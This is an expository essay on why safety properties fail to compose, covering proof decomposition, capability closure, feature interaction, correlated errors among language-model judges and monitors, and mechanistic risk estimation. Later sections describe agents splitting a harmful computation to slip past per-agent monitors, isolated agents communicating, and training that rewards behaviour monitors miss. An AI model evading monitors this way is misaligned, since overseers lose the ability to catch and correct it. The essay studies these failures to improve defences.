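Leslie Lamport, despite his work with Abadi on combining contracts, argued that splitting a system into parts usually makes proofs longer. Lamport (1997), in *Composition*, uses the example of a digital clock whose hour and minute displays don't change at quite the same moment. Between 8:59 and 9:00 it briefly shows 8:00 or 9:59. If an engineer divides the clock into an hour part and a minute part, the description of the hour part allows the minute display to do anything, so the engineer can't use it to prove how the two displays relate. For each part, the engineer has to invent an assumption about the other and show that it holds. According to Lamport, the resulting proof has, at best, exactly the same steps as a direct proof, arranged differently.

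Lamport also estimates that the length of a proof grows with the square of the length of the system's description. One caching algorithm took 50 lines to describe and a cache protocol for a new computer took 1,900, so he expected the protocol's proof to be about 1,500 times as long. By this estimate, splitting the protocol into ten descriptions of 190 lines would make each proof a hundredth as long and the total a tenth as long, if each part had an invariant that didn't involve most of the others. But Lamport argues that when parts communicate, their invariants have to mention each other's variables.

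In a later comment on the paper, Lamport gives the example of mutual exclusion, which means that two processes never use the same resource at once. Suppose each process uses a printer only while it holds a token. Both could still print at once if there were two tokens. The proof must therefore show that the whole system has exactly one token, by checking that it starts with one and that no action by either process creates or destroys one. Lamport recommends this approach, which still divides the proof into small steps, but does so by action instead of proving separate properties of each process. Sotoudeh and Yedidia's proof about the LFI sandbox does much the same.

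Lamport allows two exceptions. Splitting is worthwhile if it makes the parts small enough for a computer to check, because the computer then does the extra work. CoVeNN's gains came from splitting a network into pieces that each fit in a tool's memory. Splitting is also unavoidable for a component that will be used in several systems. In 1997 he thought this second case was unlikely to matter in practice for at least 15 years, but developers now build the same language model into many products, and they can't analyse it together with every system that will use it.

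### Letting a computer choose the split

When the best place to divide a system is hard to guess, a computer can search for it. In *Data Mining Based Decomposition for Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, Zhu, He and colleagues (2009) ignored the boundaries programmers had drawn and grouped a system's variables by how they depend on one another. Their method looks for sets of variables that often appear together in the system's update rules and gives each set a weight. It then divides the variables into two groups of limited size, keeping the total weight of the sets it splits as low as possible. An earlier method by Nam and Alur also kept related variables together but weighted every link equally. The table shows the time in seconds for five of the eight test problems.

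| Problem | Whole system | Split with equal weights | Split with learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1a | 15.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| msi6 | 43.8 | 12.1 | 9.7 |
| syncarb10 | more than 1,200 | 129.2 | 76.1 |
| peterson | 27.7 | 113.8 | 0.7 |
| guidance | 18.8 | 4.1 | 19.9 |

"Peterson" is a mutual exclusion algorithm, the kind of system Lamport considered unsuitable for splitting. One split took four times as long as checking the whole, while the other took about a fortieth as long, although this version has only nine variables. On "guidance" the ranking reversed. Most of its variables interact directly with no more than two others, and Zhu and colleagues think this left too few patterns for their method to learn from. They also tried five limits on how uneven the groups could be and picked a suitable one for each problem, so an engineer with a new system would need some extra time to choose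 a limit.

In a dense neural network, every neuron in a layer receives all the outputs of the layer before it, so a list of which neurons depend on which gives no basis for choosing where to divide it into modules. The sizes of the weights are more informative, but the clusters that Golechha and colleagues found in trained models were still closely interconnected.

A computer can also split a system into components that are too small. Checking them may require so many assumptions about each other that it takes longer than checking the whole system. One remedy is to rejoin some of the components before verifying anything.

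Lamport wanted engineers to find an invariant for the whole system. Dardik and Kang (2025), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, aim for the same kind of proof but search for one local invariant per component. They give each component a contract, and only that component's own steps have to preserve its local invariant. Together, the local invariants form an invariant for the whole system.

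Their running example is a protocol by which several databases agree to commit a transaction or abandon it. No database may commit if another abandons. Each database reports to a manager when it is prepared to commit, and can abandon the transaction by itself only before it reports. The manager orders the databases to commit only after all of them have reported, and it never orders some to commit and others to abandon. An engineer can show that the databases never disagree using only these two facts about the manager, without knowing how it keeps track of the reports.

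Dardik and Kang also applied the method to a protocol that the database company MongoDB uses to keep copies of data consistent. They say that no existing automatic technique could find an invariant for it, but that theirs found one with people doing part of the work. In both examples, engineers had written the system as named variables and actions before anyone tried to split it. An analyst of a trained network has to find the equivalent of those variables first.

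## Harms that need several parts together

Checking each part separately can fail even when a system is small enough to analyse completely. Suppose a system holds a secret bit s and tosses a fair coin to get a second bit k. One part publishes s XOR k, which is 0 if the two bits are equal and 1 if they differ. Another part publishes k.

| Secret s | Coin k | First part publishes | Second part publishes |
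|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The first output is 0 half the time whatever s is, so it reveals nothing about s. The second output is only the coin toss. Each part would therefore pass any test of its output alone, but anyone who sees both outputs can work out s on every run, because s is 0 if they are equal and 1 if they differ.

The leak arises because both parts read k. They never send each other messages, so it doesn't come from feedback, as McCullough's and McLean's leaks did. If each part tossed its own coin, the two outputs together would reveal nothing about s, so an inspector has to count k as an interface. Testing every pair of parts can also miss a leak. With two coins, k₁ and k₂, three parts could publish k₁, k₂ and s XOR k₁ XOR k₂. All three outputs together reveal s, although any two are random. The same construction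 works for any number of parts.

A harm has a conjunctive dependency when several capabilities together make it possible but none does alone. This is the opposite of redundancy, because removing any one of the capabilities prevents the harm.

### Rules with several preconditions

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) gives a general model of such dependencies. Each capability is a node. A rule lists preconditions and the capabilities they jointly make available, and it applies only when all its preconditions are present. The closure of a set of capabilities A, written cl(A), is every capability the system can reach from A by applying the rules until they add nothing new. In this model, a system never loses a capability.

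Spera's example is an assistant that books a trip to Paris. It starts with two capabilities, interpreting the user's request and retrieving the user's profile.

| Round | Preconditions | New capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Request | Flight search, hotel search, visa check |
| 2 | Profile, flight search, hotel search | Finding the best price |
| 3 | Best price, visa check | Flight booking |
| 3 | Best price | Hotel booking |
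| 4 | Flight booking, hotel booking | Itinerary |
| 4 | Flight booking | Travel insurance |
| 4 | Hotel booking | Local activities |
| 5 | Flight booking, hotel booking, insurance | Discounted bundle |

After five rounds the assistant has all twelve capabilities, and no rule can add another.

Suppose the owner forbids flight booking because it spends money. An agent that can only interpret requests reaches only the two searches and the visa check. An agent that has only the user's profile reaches nothing new. Each is safe alone, but if they pool their capabilities, they can book flights by the third round.

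Spera's theorem states this in general. Let F be the set of forbidden capabilities, and call A safe if cl(A) contains nothing from F. Then two safe sets A and B can have an unsafe union. The proof needs only three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and f, with f forbidden, and one rule that produces f from u₁ and u₂:

cl({u₁}) = {u₁}, cl({u₂}) = {u₂}, but cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}.

This couldn't happen if every rule had a single precondition. Anything two agents reached together would then trace back, step by step, to a single capability that one of them started with, so that agent could have reached it alone.

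### What the theorem rules out

Spera acknowledges that the counterexample is elementary and that the effect is well known in logic, in models of concurrent processes and in computer security, where attackers have long combined permissions. Spera presents the application to AI agents as the new contribution, and also discloses a provisional patent on the method, which is a reason to check the paper's claims of usefulness carefully.

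The theorem shows that a combination can be unsafe even when each part has been judged safe. Separate analysis is still useful if the analyst reports each part's capabilities and not only whether it is safe. Someone who knows the rules can then pool the lists of capabilities and compute the closure.

The computation takes little computing time. The algorithm counts each rule's missing preconditions, lowers the count whenever one becomes available, and fires the rule when the count reaches zero. With n capabilities and m rules of at most k preconditions each, the work grows in proportion to n + mk. A system with 1,000 capabilities and 10,000 rules of up to five preconditions would need roughly 51,000 steps. Spera also proves that deciding whether a system can reach a given capability is P-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems that computers can solve efficiently. Dividing the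 work among many processors therefore probably can't speed it up much.

If all the agents together can't reach anything forbidden, no subset of them can, because adding capabilities never makes the closure smaller. Computing one closure therefore avoids checking every subset separately, which is impossible for attention heads because there are too many combinations. But this works only because capabilities in Spera's model accumulate and never cancel. Some attention heads suppress others, so a network that behaves safely as a whole may still contain a harmful ability that appears when one part is missing.

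If the pooled set is unsafe, the analyst will want to know which combinations to avoid. A minimal unsafe set is one that becomes safe if any member is removed. In the Paris example with flight booking forbidden, there are five:

- flight booking itself
- the request and the profile
- the request and the best price
- the best price and the visa check
- the profile, both searches and the visa check

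The last set has four members, and any three of them together are harmless. A team of agents is unsafe exactly when its pooled capabilities include all of at least one of these sets.

Two of Spera's further results don't hold up. One is that deciding whether a given set is a minimal unsafe set is coNP-complete, which would make it as hard as proving that a logic puzzle has no solution. But the closure algorithm can decide this quickly by computing one closure for the whole set and one with each member left out, so a set of 20 capabilities takes 21 closures. Listing all the minimal unsafe sets can still be slow, because there may be so many. If a forbidden capability needs 20 ingredients, and either of two tools can supply each one, there are more than a million minimal unsafe sets of tools.

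Spera also claims that new capabilities bring diminishing returns, so that adding the most useful one at each step always achieves at least 63 per cent of the best possible gain. The three-node example contradicts this, since u₁ and u₂ each add one capability on their own but three together. Neither error affects the main theorem or the closure algorithm.

The main difficulty in practice is knowing the rules. If the list omits one, the closure can make an unsafe combination look safe. For a learned system, nobody has written down what a model can do with a calendar and a mailbox together. An analyst could include every rule that seems possible, but this over-approximation might forbid most useful combinations.

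### How common such combinations are

Spera examined 900 records of AI agents using tools, taken from two public benchmarks, and found conjunctive dependencies in 42.6 per cent of them (95 per cent confidence interval 39.4 to 45.8). A conjunctive dependency is any step that needs several inputs at once, such as booking a flight only after finding a price and checking visas. The rate was 47.4 per cent in the first benchmark and 36.5 per cent in the second. These figures show that such dependencies are common in ordinary work, but they don't measure harm. An automatic procedure identified the dependencies in the first benchmark, and tests on two further benchmarks were still pending.

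Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Skills Collide*, looked for dangerous combinations of skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that users add to AI coding assistants. They collected 1,520 skills from a public registry called ClawHub and used a scanner to label each with up to eight capabilities, such as reading files or sending data over a network. They then declared ten combinations of capabilities forbidden. For example, an assistant that can both read files and send data could send a user's private files to a stranger.

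Of these skills, 651 contained none of the forbidden combinations on their own. The scanner flagged 22.25 per cent of the 211,575 possible pairs of these 651 skills. Many of these were false alarms, because the scanner matched patterns in text and could be triggered by a phrase such as "no API keys needed". A person reviewed 200 of the scanner's findings, 20 for each forbidden combination. After weighting by how often each combination occurred, 18.2 per cent of the findings were real risks.

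Wang and colleagues estimate from this that about 4 per cent of the pairs are risky, assuming that when the scanner flags a pair for several reasons, the reasons are either all right or all wrong. There was only one reviewer, who saw the verdicts of two language models before deciding, so the estimate could be quite inaccurate. At that rate, someone who picked 20 of the 651 skills at random would have 190 pairs, about eight of them risky on average.

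A joint check of everything a user has installed takes less than a millisecond, but it covers only the ten declared combinations and depends on the scanner's labels. A risky pair may not lead to harm. In a control experiment, six models were no more likely to comply with a harmful request when such a pair was installed. The combination determines what an assistant could do, but what it does also depends on the model and the request.

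### Feature interaction in telephone networks

Telephone engineers had the same problem with features they had specified themselves. Computer-controlled switches made features such as call forwarding possible in the 1960s, and companies kept adding more, which customers could turn on in many combinations. *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction* (Zave, 1999) defines a feature interaction as any way in which features modify or influence another feature in determining how the whole system behaves.

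In one of Zave's cases, Bob forwards all his calls to Carol, and Carol blocks all calls from Alice. The forwarding feature labels each forwarded call with Bob's address, because Bob is responsible for that part of the connection. Carol's blocking feature compares the address on each incoming call with her list of blocked addresses. When Alice calls Bob, the network forwards the call to Carol, and Carol's phone rings because the call appears to come from Bob.

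Both features worked as intended, but the same address can mean either the person responsible for the connection or the person calling. If Carol misses the call and uses a feature that rings the last caller back, it dials Bob's number, and the network forwards her call to her own phone. Written contracts could expose the conflict, since the blocking feature relies on the address to identify the caller and the forwarding feature doesn't guarantee that it will.

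In another of Zave's cases, Bob writes to Alice through a service that hides his email address. He then goes on holiday and turns on automatic replies, which go out from his real address. When Alice next writes to him, the automatic reply reveals who he is.

Interactions were common even among a few telephone features. *Making a Simple Interface Complex* (Griffeth, 1996) examined eight widely used features, including call waiting, three-way calling and emergency calls. Of the 28 possible pairs, 20 had documented interactions, and there were 37 interactions in total. For example, call waiting and three-way calling both relied on the same signal, a brief press of the phone's hook. The network usually handled such conflicts by turning one feature off while the other was in use.

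Zave stresses, however, that many interactions are useful, as when two features could both handle a busy line and a priority rule lets one override the other. The settings may not determine which outcome is right. Suppose Alice forwards her calls to Bob, and Bob forwards his to Carol's phone. If Alice is on holiday and Bob is her secretary, her calls should follow him to Carol's phone. If Bob is on holiday and Alice is borrowing his office, her calls shouldn't go to Carol, who is Bob's secretary. In Spera's terms, an engineer can't work out the forbidden set F from the features alone.

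### Accidents in which nothing breaks

In 1984 the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some accidents in tightly coupled systems are "normal", because they result from behaviour that the system's design already allows. In these systems, trouble in one part spreads to others before anyone can intervene. Leveson warns in her handbook on hazard analysis that components can interact unsafely even when each one works, and she treats safety as a property of the whole system. On this view, even a reliable component is safe or unsafe only as part of a particular system.

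*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) draws on both writers to criticise how developers test AI. (AUC, the area under a curve, is a common score for a model's accuracy.) It argues that benchmark scores, tests of fairness or alignment, and resistance to altered inputs describe a component, so good results are necessary but can't establish that the hospital or office using the model is safe. Using a single large model doesn't avoid the problem, because the model itself combines a vast number of parts, inputs and human decisions.

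One of their examples is the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing added a subsystem to the aircraft and told regulators that the subsystem's successful record in a military tanker was sufficient evidence. But the 737 MAX version differed in important ways, and Boeing didn't tell pilots about the differences. Two fatal crashes followed, and airlines had to ground the aircraft for more than a year. The tanker's record was evidence about the subsystem together with its surroundings, which were different in the 737 MAX.

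Another example is a model that helped choose which patients should receive extra care. It used patients' healthcare costs as a measure of how ill they were. Because of inequalities in American society, less is spent on Black patients than on white patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated Black patients' needs. A test of how well it predicted costs would not have revealed this.

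These cases show that component tests can miss serious dangers. They don't show how often this happens, because Kroll and colleagues selected disasters that had already occurred. Their definition of a system also includes managers, incentives and culture, and nobody could write a complete set of rules for these and compute the closure. An engineer who defines the system more narrowly can prove more about it, but may leave out the interaction that causes the accident.

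### Agents that are safe only in some company

Groups of AI agents raise the same problem when developers test each agent separately. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) proves that no list of approved agents can solve it in general. Suppose agent A₁ always sends the number 1 and agent A₂ always sends 2. Agent B₁ runs a dangerous program if it receives a 1, B₂ does so if it receives a 2, and otherwise each does nothing. All four agents are harmless alone, and pairing an A agent with a B agent is dangerous only when their numbers match.

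Suppose an inspector wants a list such that two agents are safe together exactly when both are on it. A₁ and B₂ are safe together, so both must be on the list. A₂ and B₁ are also safe together, so they must be on it too. But then A₁ and B₁ are both on the list, although they are dangerous together.

Contracts would handle this example. A₁ guarantees that it sends only 1, and B₂ is safe if it never receives 2, so the inspector can approve that pair and reject A₁ with B₁. But to write B₂'s contract, the inspector has to know how B₂ responds to messages from other agents as well as to its user's requests. This is easy for an agent that reads one number, but nobody can test a language model on every message it might receive.

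In Franco and Gershenson's second result, which resembles the split secret, one agent can perform the first half of a dangerous computation and send the result to another agent, which performs the second half. Even a perfect monitor on each agent would allow this, because neither half is dangerous alone. A monitor that saw both agents' work would at least have the necessary information, but the agents may belong to different companies with separate safety checks. Franco and Gershenson compare the July 2026 incident, in which supposedly isolated OpenAI agents communicated, to an infection that spreads from agent to agent through messages. Researchers have also combined individually safe models to achieve harmful ends.

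The software that connects agents can also be a weak point. *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (2026) examines protocols, the rules by which agents exchange messages and use tools. It checks 43 security requirements in eight models of combined protocols and finds counterexamples to 30. In one common arrangement, a coordinating program receives a tool's output through one protocol and uses another to direct other agents. Such connecting programs often contain the most security-critical logic, but usually neither protocol's security rules cover them, so there may be no one responsible for checking them.

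## Estimating the whole when parts may fail together

Worst-case bounds must allow for every combination of errors, however unlikely. An engineer who can accept a small chance of failure can instead estimate how often each part fails and combine the rates, but some ways of combining them are valid only if the parts fail independently.

### Adding and multiplying failure rates

Suppose a system has 100 parts, each part fails in one case in 10,000, and any failure causes an accident. Accidents then happen in at most 100 × 1/10,000 = 1 per cent of cases. This holds however the parts interact, because a case in which two parts fail counts as only one accident.

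With backups, an accident happens only if every safeguard fails. For two safeguards A and B,

P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails, given that A has failed).

Suppose safeguards A and B each fail once in 1,000 cases. If their failures are independent, both fail together once in a million cases. Without independence, the two rates guarantee only that joint failures happen at most once in 1,000 cases, which is the rate if B fails whenever A does. Joint failures could also be rarer than one in a million if the safeguards tend to fail on different inputs. Assuming independence therefore makes the estimate 1,000 times lower than the guaranteed upper limit, and testing each safeguard alone cannot justify that reduction.

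Engineers could test the pair instead of assuming independence, but this takes many tests. They need to know how often B misses the cases that A misses. If B catches 3,000 of these cases in a row, the engineers can be about 95 per cent confident that it misses fewer than one in 1,000 of them. A misses only one case in 1,000, so finding those 3,000 cases takes about three million tests of A.

### Common causes

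A common-cause failure is one in which a single event disables several parts, such as a power cut that stops both a pump and its backup. Reliability engineers often estimate the effect with the beta-factor model. It assumes that a fraction β of each part's failures come from a cause that disables all the parts, and that the rest are independent. If each of n parts fails with a small probability p, the chance that they all fail is approximately

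βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ.

The table uses safeguards that each fail once in 1,000 cases.

| Safeguards | Independent | β = 1% | β = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 2 | 1 in a million | 1 in 91,000 | 1 in 9,900 |
| 3 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

If 10 per cent of failures have a common cause, two safeguards fail together about a hundred times as often as they would if they were independent. A third safeguard then adds almost no protection, because the common cause disables it too. The model is crude, since a real cause might disable only two of the three safeguards. Engineers also have to estimate β from experience with similar equipment.

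Safeguards built from language models can fail together for many reasons. Suppose a developer uses one model to watch an AI agent's actions and another to review its transcripts. If both come from the same base model, they probably share many blind spots. Even models from different companies learn from much of the same text and go through similar later training. An attacker can also search for an input that gets past both models, and failure rates measured on ordinary inputs would be a poor guide to the risk of such an attack.

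### How often language models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent for random choices. Some of this agreement may come from questions with one especially tempting wrong answer. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies made them. One model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. Models from different companies therefore can't be assumed to fail independently.

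Newer models also tend to err together. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and xAI's Grok 4.5 to pick the better response in 400 pairs with known answers. Each model was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, where 0 means independent and 1 means identical, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

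If two judges each err 8 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong in 0.64 per cent of cases. A rate 7.7 times as high is about 4.9 per cent, which means that when one judge is wrong, the other is also wrong about 60 per cent of the time (a β of about 0.6). These figures are imprecise because each judge made only about 30 errors.

For rarer failures, the same correlation would matter far more. If each safeguard fails with probability p and the correlation is ρ, joint failures are

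1 + ρ(1 − p)/p

times as common as independence predicts. With ρ = 0.56, this is about 7 when p is 8 per cent and about 560 when p is one in 1,000. The correlation may be quite different for failures that rare, and 400 pairs are far too few to find out.

Larger panels don't solve the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independence predicts fewer than one. The majority was right 72.0 per cent of the time, about the same as the best single judge (71.8 per cent) and far below the 94 per cent expected of independent judges. A standard formula converts n correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones:

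n_eff = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ).

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only 1/0.391, or about 2.6. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But differences between items in how much people disagreed explained only 6.8 per cent of the shortfall.

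The correlation extends beyond questions with a fixed set of answers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of three models forecasting real events had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with typically 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

Using more varied models reduces the correlation between their errors but can also reduce accuracy. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, the leading models' errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of smaller, openly available models. Adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the equivalent number of independent judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. The majority vote of this mixed panel was right 91.5 per cent of the time, while a panel of only GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 reached 93.3 per cent.

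A weaker but different model may be more useful if any single objection can stop an action. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent. A system that stopped at every objection could benefit when only one model was right, but it would also stop at every false alarm.

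Developers who want safeguards with different weaknesses need a way to choose them. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models by compressing pairs of their answers together. The compressed file is smaller when the models write in similar patterns. On ten other benchmarks, the pairs with the least similar patterns had about half as much excess shared failure as the most similar pairs. Comparing the meanings of the answers did not help identify pairs with less shared failure. The relationship was modest, and developers would still have to test whether it holds for missed attacks as well as wrong answers.

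### Presuming independence and then correcting it

Mathematicians also estimate how often two things happen together, and they often start by assuming independence. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, propose making this a general method. To estimate the average of a product XY, start with

E[XY] ≈ E[X]E[Y],

where E means the average, and revise the estimate whenever someone finds a way in which X and Y are related.

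Their main example is twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. A number near x is prime with probability about 1/ln x, where ln is the natural logarithm. If the primality of x and x + 2 were independent, both would be prime with probability about 1/(ln x)². Adding these probabilities for all numbers up to a million gives about 6,250 pairs.

But the two events are related. Every prime above 2 is odd, so if x is prime, x + 2 is odd too, which doubles its chance of being prime. Accounting for divisibility by 3 multiplies the estimate by 3/4, and accounting for divisibility by 5 multiplies it by 15/16. Together, all such corrections multiply it by about 1.32, giving roughly 8,250 pairs, compared with the true number of 8,169.

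The same starting assumption fails completely for primes that differ by 1. It again predicts about 6,250 pairs below a million, but the only pair is 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even and 2 is the only even prime. Evenness acts like a common cause, except that it prevents both numbers from being prime together.

Christiano and colleagues pointed out that the probabilities in such an estimate leave out the chance that someone will later notice a relation that overturns it. They also expected that a valid correction would sometimes make an estimate worse. With twin primes, correcting only for even numbers raises the estimate from 6,250 pairs to about 12,500, which is further from the true count. They listed properties that a formal version of the method should have, but knew of no procedure with all of them.

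### Estimating the chance of a catastrophe

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Christiano and colleagues did this work, wants to apply it to neural networks. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a detector that calls an output catastrophic only if the output meets three conditions. Suppose each condition is true of one output in a million. If an analysis of the network shows that the conditions are independent, all three are true with probability 10⁻¹⁸. Finding such an output by random testing would take about 10¹⁸ samples, but about three million are enough to estimate the three separate rates.

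The estimate depends heavily on how reliable that analysis is. If 1 per cent of the cases of each condition had a common cause that triggered all three, the probability would be about 10⁻⁸, which is ten billion times higher.

ARC described its plan in 2026 as a sequence of steps:

1. Watch the network during training and record structure as it forms in the weights.
2. Turn this record into advice for a mechanistic estimator, which is a procedure that works out a network's average behaviour from its weights and never assumes that untested inputs resemble tested ones.
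3. Use the estimator and a description of the inputs the network will receive to estimate the chance of catastrophic failure.
4. Train the network to lower that estimate.

The first step is necessary because inspecting the finished weights may not reveal enough. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no feasible inspection reveals anything beyond its inputs and outputs. The fourth step creates another risk because training could lower the estimate by exploiting the estimator's mistakes instead of making the network safer. The estimator therefore has to stay accurate even on a network that training has optimised against it.

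According to ARC, splitting a network into simple pieces is enough only if the pieces cannot coordinate, because deception can come from how they interact even if no single neuron could deceive anyone. In practice, many of ARC's algorithms express the final estimate as a combination of terms with no known correlation between them.

### Which networks the method can handle

The clearest success so far is with untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for estimating the average output, over random inputs, of networks made entirely of MLP layers with random weights. People normally estimate this average by running the network many times, but this method doesn't run the network at all.

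The method carries a statistical summary of the activations, made up of cumulants, from one layer to the next. First-order cumulants are averages, second-order ones describe how much each value varies and how pairs of values vary together, and higher-order ones describe relations in larger groups. In the earlier example of two wires that carry the same number, suppose the variance on each wire is 1. If the wires were independent, the difference a − b would have a variance of 1 + 1 = 2. Including their covariance, which is also 1, corrects this to 1 + 1 − 2 × 1 = 0, which is right because the difference never changes.

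For a network with n neurons in each layer, Wu and colleagues prove that their best algorithm matches the accuracy of sampling with about n times less computation. The proof requires a fixed number of layers, very wide layers, a high target accuracy and polynomial activation functions, so it does not cover ReLU. In experiments on ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the arithmetic that sampling did, but it often took longer to run because nobody had optimised the code for the hardware.

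The results on rare events matter more for safety. Taking N samples reveals almost nothing about events with probabilities much smaller than 1/N. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the new method, using a similar amount of computation, sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N to within 30 per cent.

Wide random networks suit the method because neurons in the same layer are only weakly related, and less so as the layer gets wider, so the presumption of independence is nearly right from the start. Training can create strong relations that can't be detected by looking at pairs of neurons, like the one between the secret bit, the coin toss and their XOR in the earlier example of a leak. If the secret is equally likely to be 0 or 1, a calculation that uses only pairwise relations gives a 1/8 chance that all three are 0.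 The true chance is 1/4, because the XOR is always 0 when the other two are. Third-order cumulants would correct this error, but the important relations in a trained network could involve much larger groups, and there are far too many groups to track them all.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes that the advice recorded during training will identify the groups that matter. This has not yet worked for a fully trained network. In 2025 ARC reported partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the second set of weights had been trained. The problem is also unsolved for random networks whose depth grows in proportion to their width.

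*AlgZoo*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), presents the programme's general claim as a conjecture that a mechanistic estimator with suitable advice can always do at least as well as random sampling for the same amount of computation. ARC says that it does not fully understand a single non-trivial example of finding structure and turning it into advice, and that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag". It has done little work on defining a catastrophe mathematically. Its estimates for large language models are therefore still a plan.

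### Safety cases built from modules

Developers need to justify their decisions before such estimates exist. They can do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It consists of claims, supporting evidence such as test results, and an explanation of why the evidence is sufficient.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes building safety cases from reusable templates. A developer might combine separate modules on robustness, misuse and the remaining risk into a single argument. This would save work and make safety cases easier to compare. The paper's survey of 112 studies found that many safety cases don't state how independent or recent their evidence is, so a template that required this information would already be an improvement.

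Some of the templates rely on independence. A "barrier" argument, for example, uses several independent safeguards against the same harm, such as an automatic filter followed by human review. Suppose one module shows that the filter catches 99 per cent of harmful outputs and another shows that reviewers catch 99 per cent of those they see. Multiplying the two miss rates suggests that one harmful output in 10,000 gets through.

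But suppose reviewers see only what the filter flags, and can release anything they think is harmless. They can't catch the 1 per cent of harmful outputs that the filter misses, and they wrongly release 1 per cent of the rest. About 2 per cent of harmful outputs get through, 200 times the figure obtained by multiplying the two error rates. Both modules are correct, but combining them requires a further claim about which outputs reach the reviewers. A reusable module could state this claim as an assumption, as a contract does, and whoever combines the modules would have to check it.

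For two AI monitors, the further claim would be about the mistakes they share. Evidence could include testing the second monitor on attacks the first has missed and searching for inputs that get past both. Having different suppliers would be weak evidence that the monitors fail independently, given how closely the errors of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 matched. Even an accurate joint failure rate would not cover harms that happen without any component failing.

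In September 2026 OpenAI called for safety cases in training, where it is especially hard to keep monitors' failures independent. If developers reward a model whenever a monitor finds nothing wrong, training can favour bad behaviour that the monitor misses. A second monitor with similar blind spots will tend to miss it too, so the two may fail together more often at the end of training than at the start. Lee, Zhu and colleagues warn that retraining and fine-tuning can invalidate earlier evidence, so developers would have to keep measuring the joint failure rate as the model changes.
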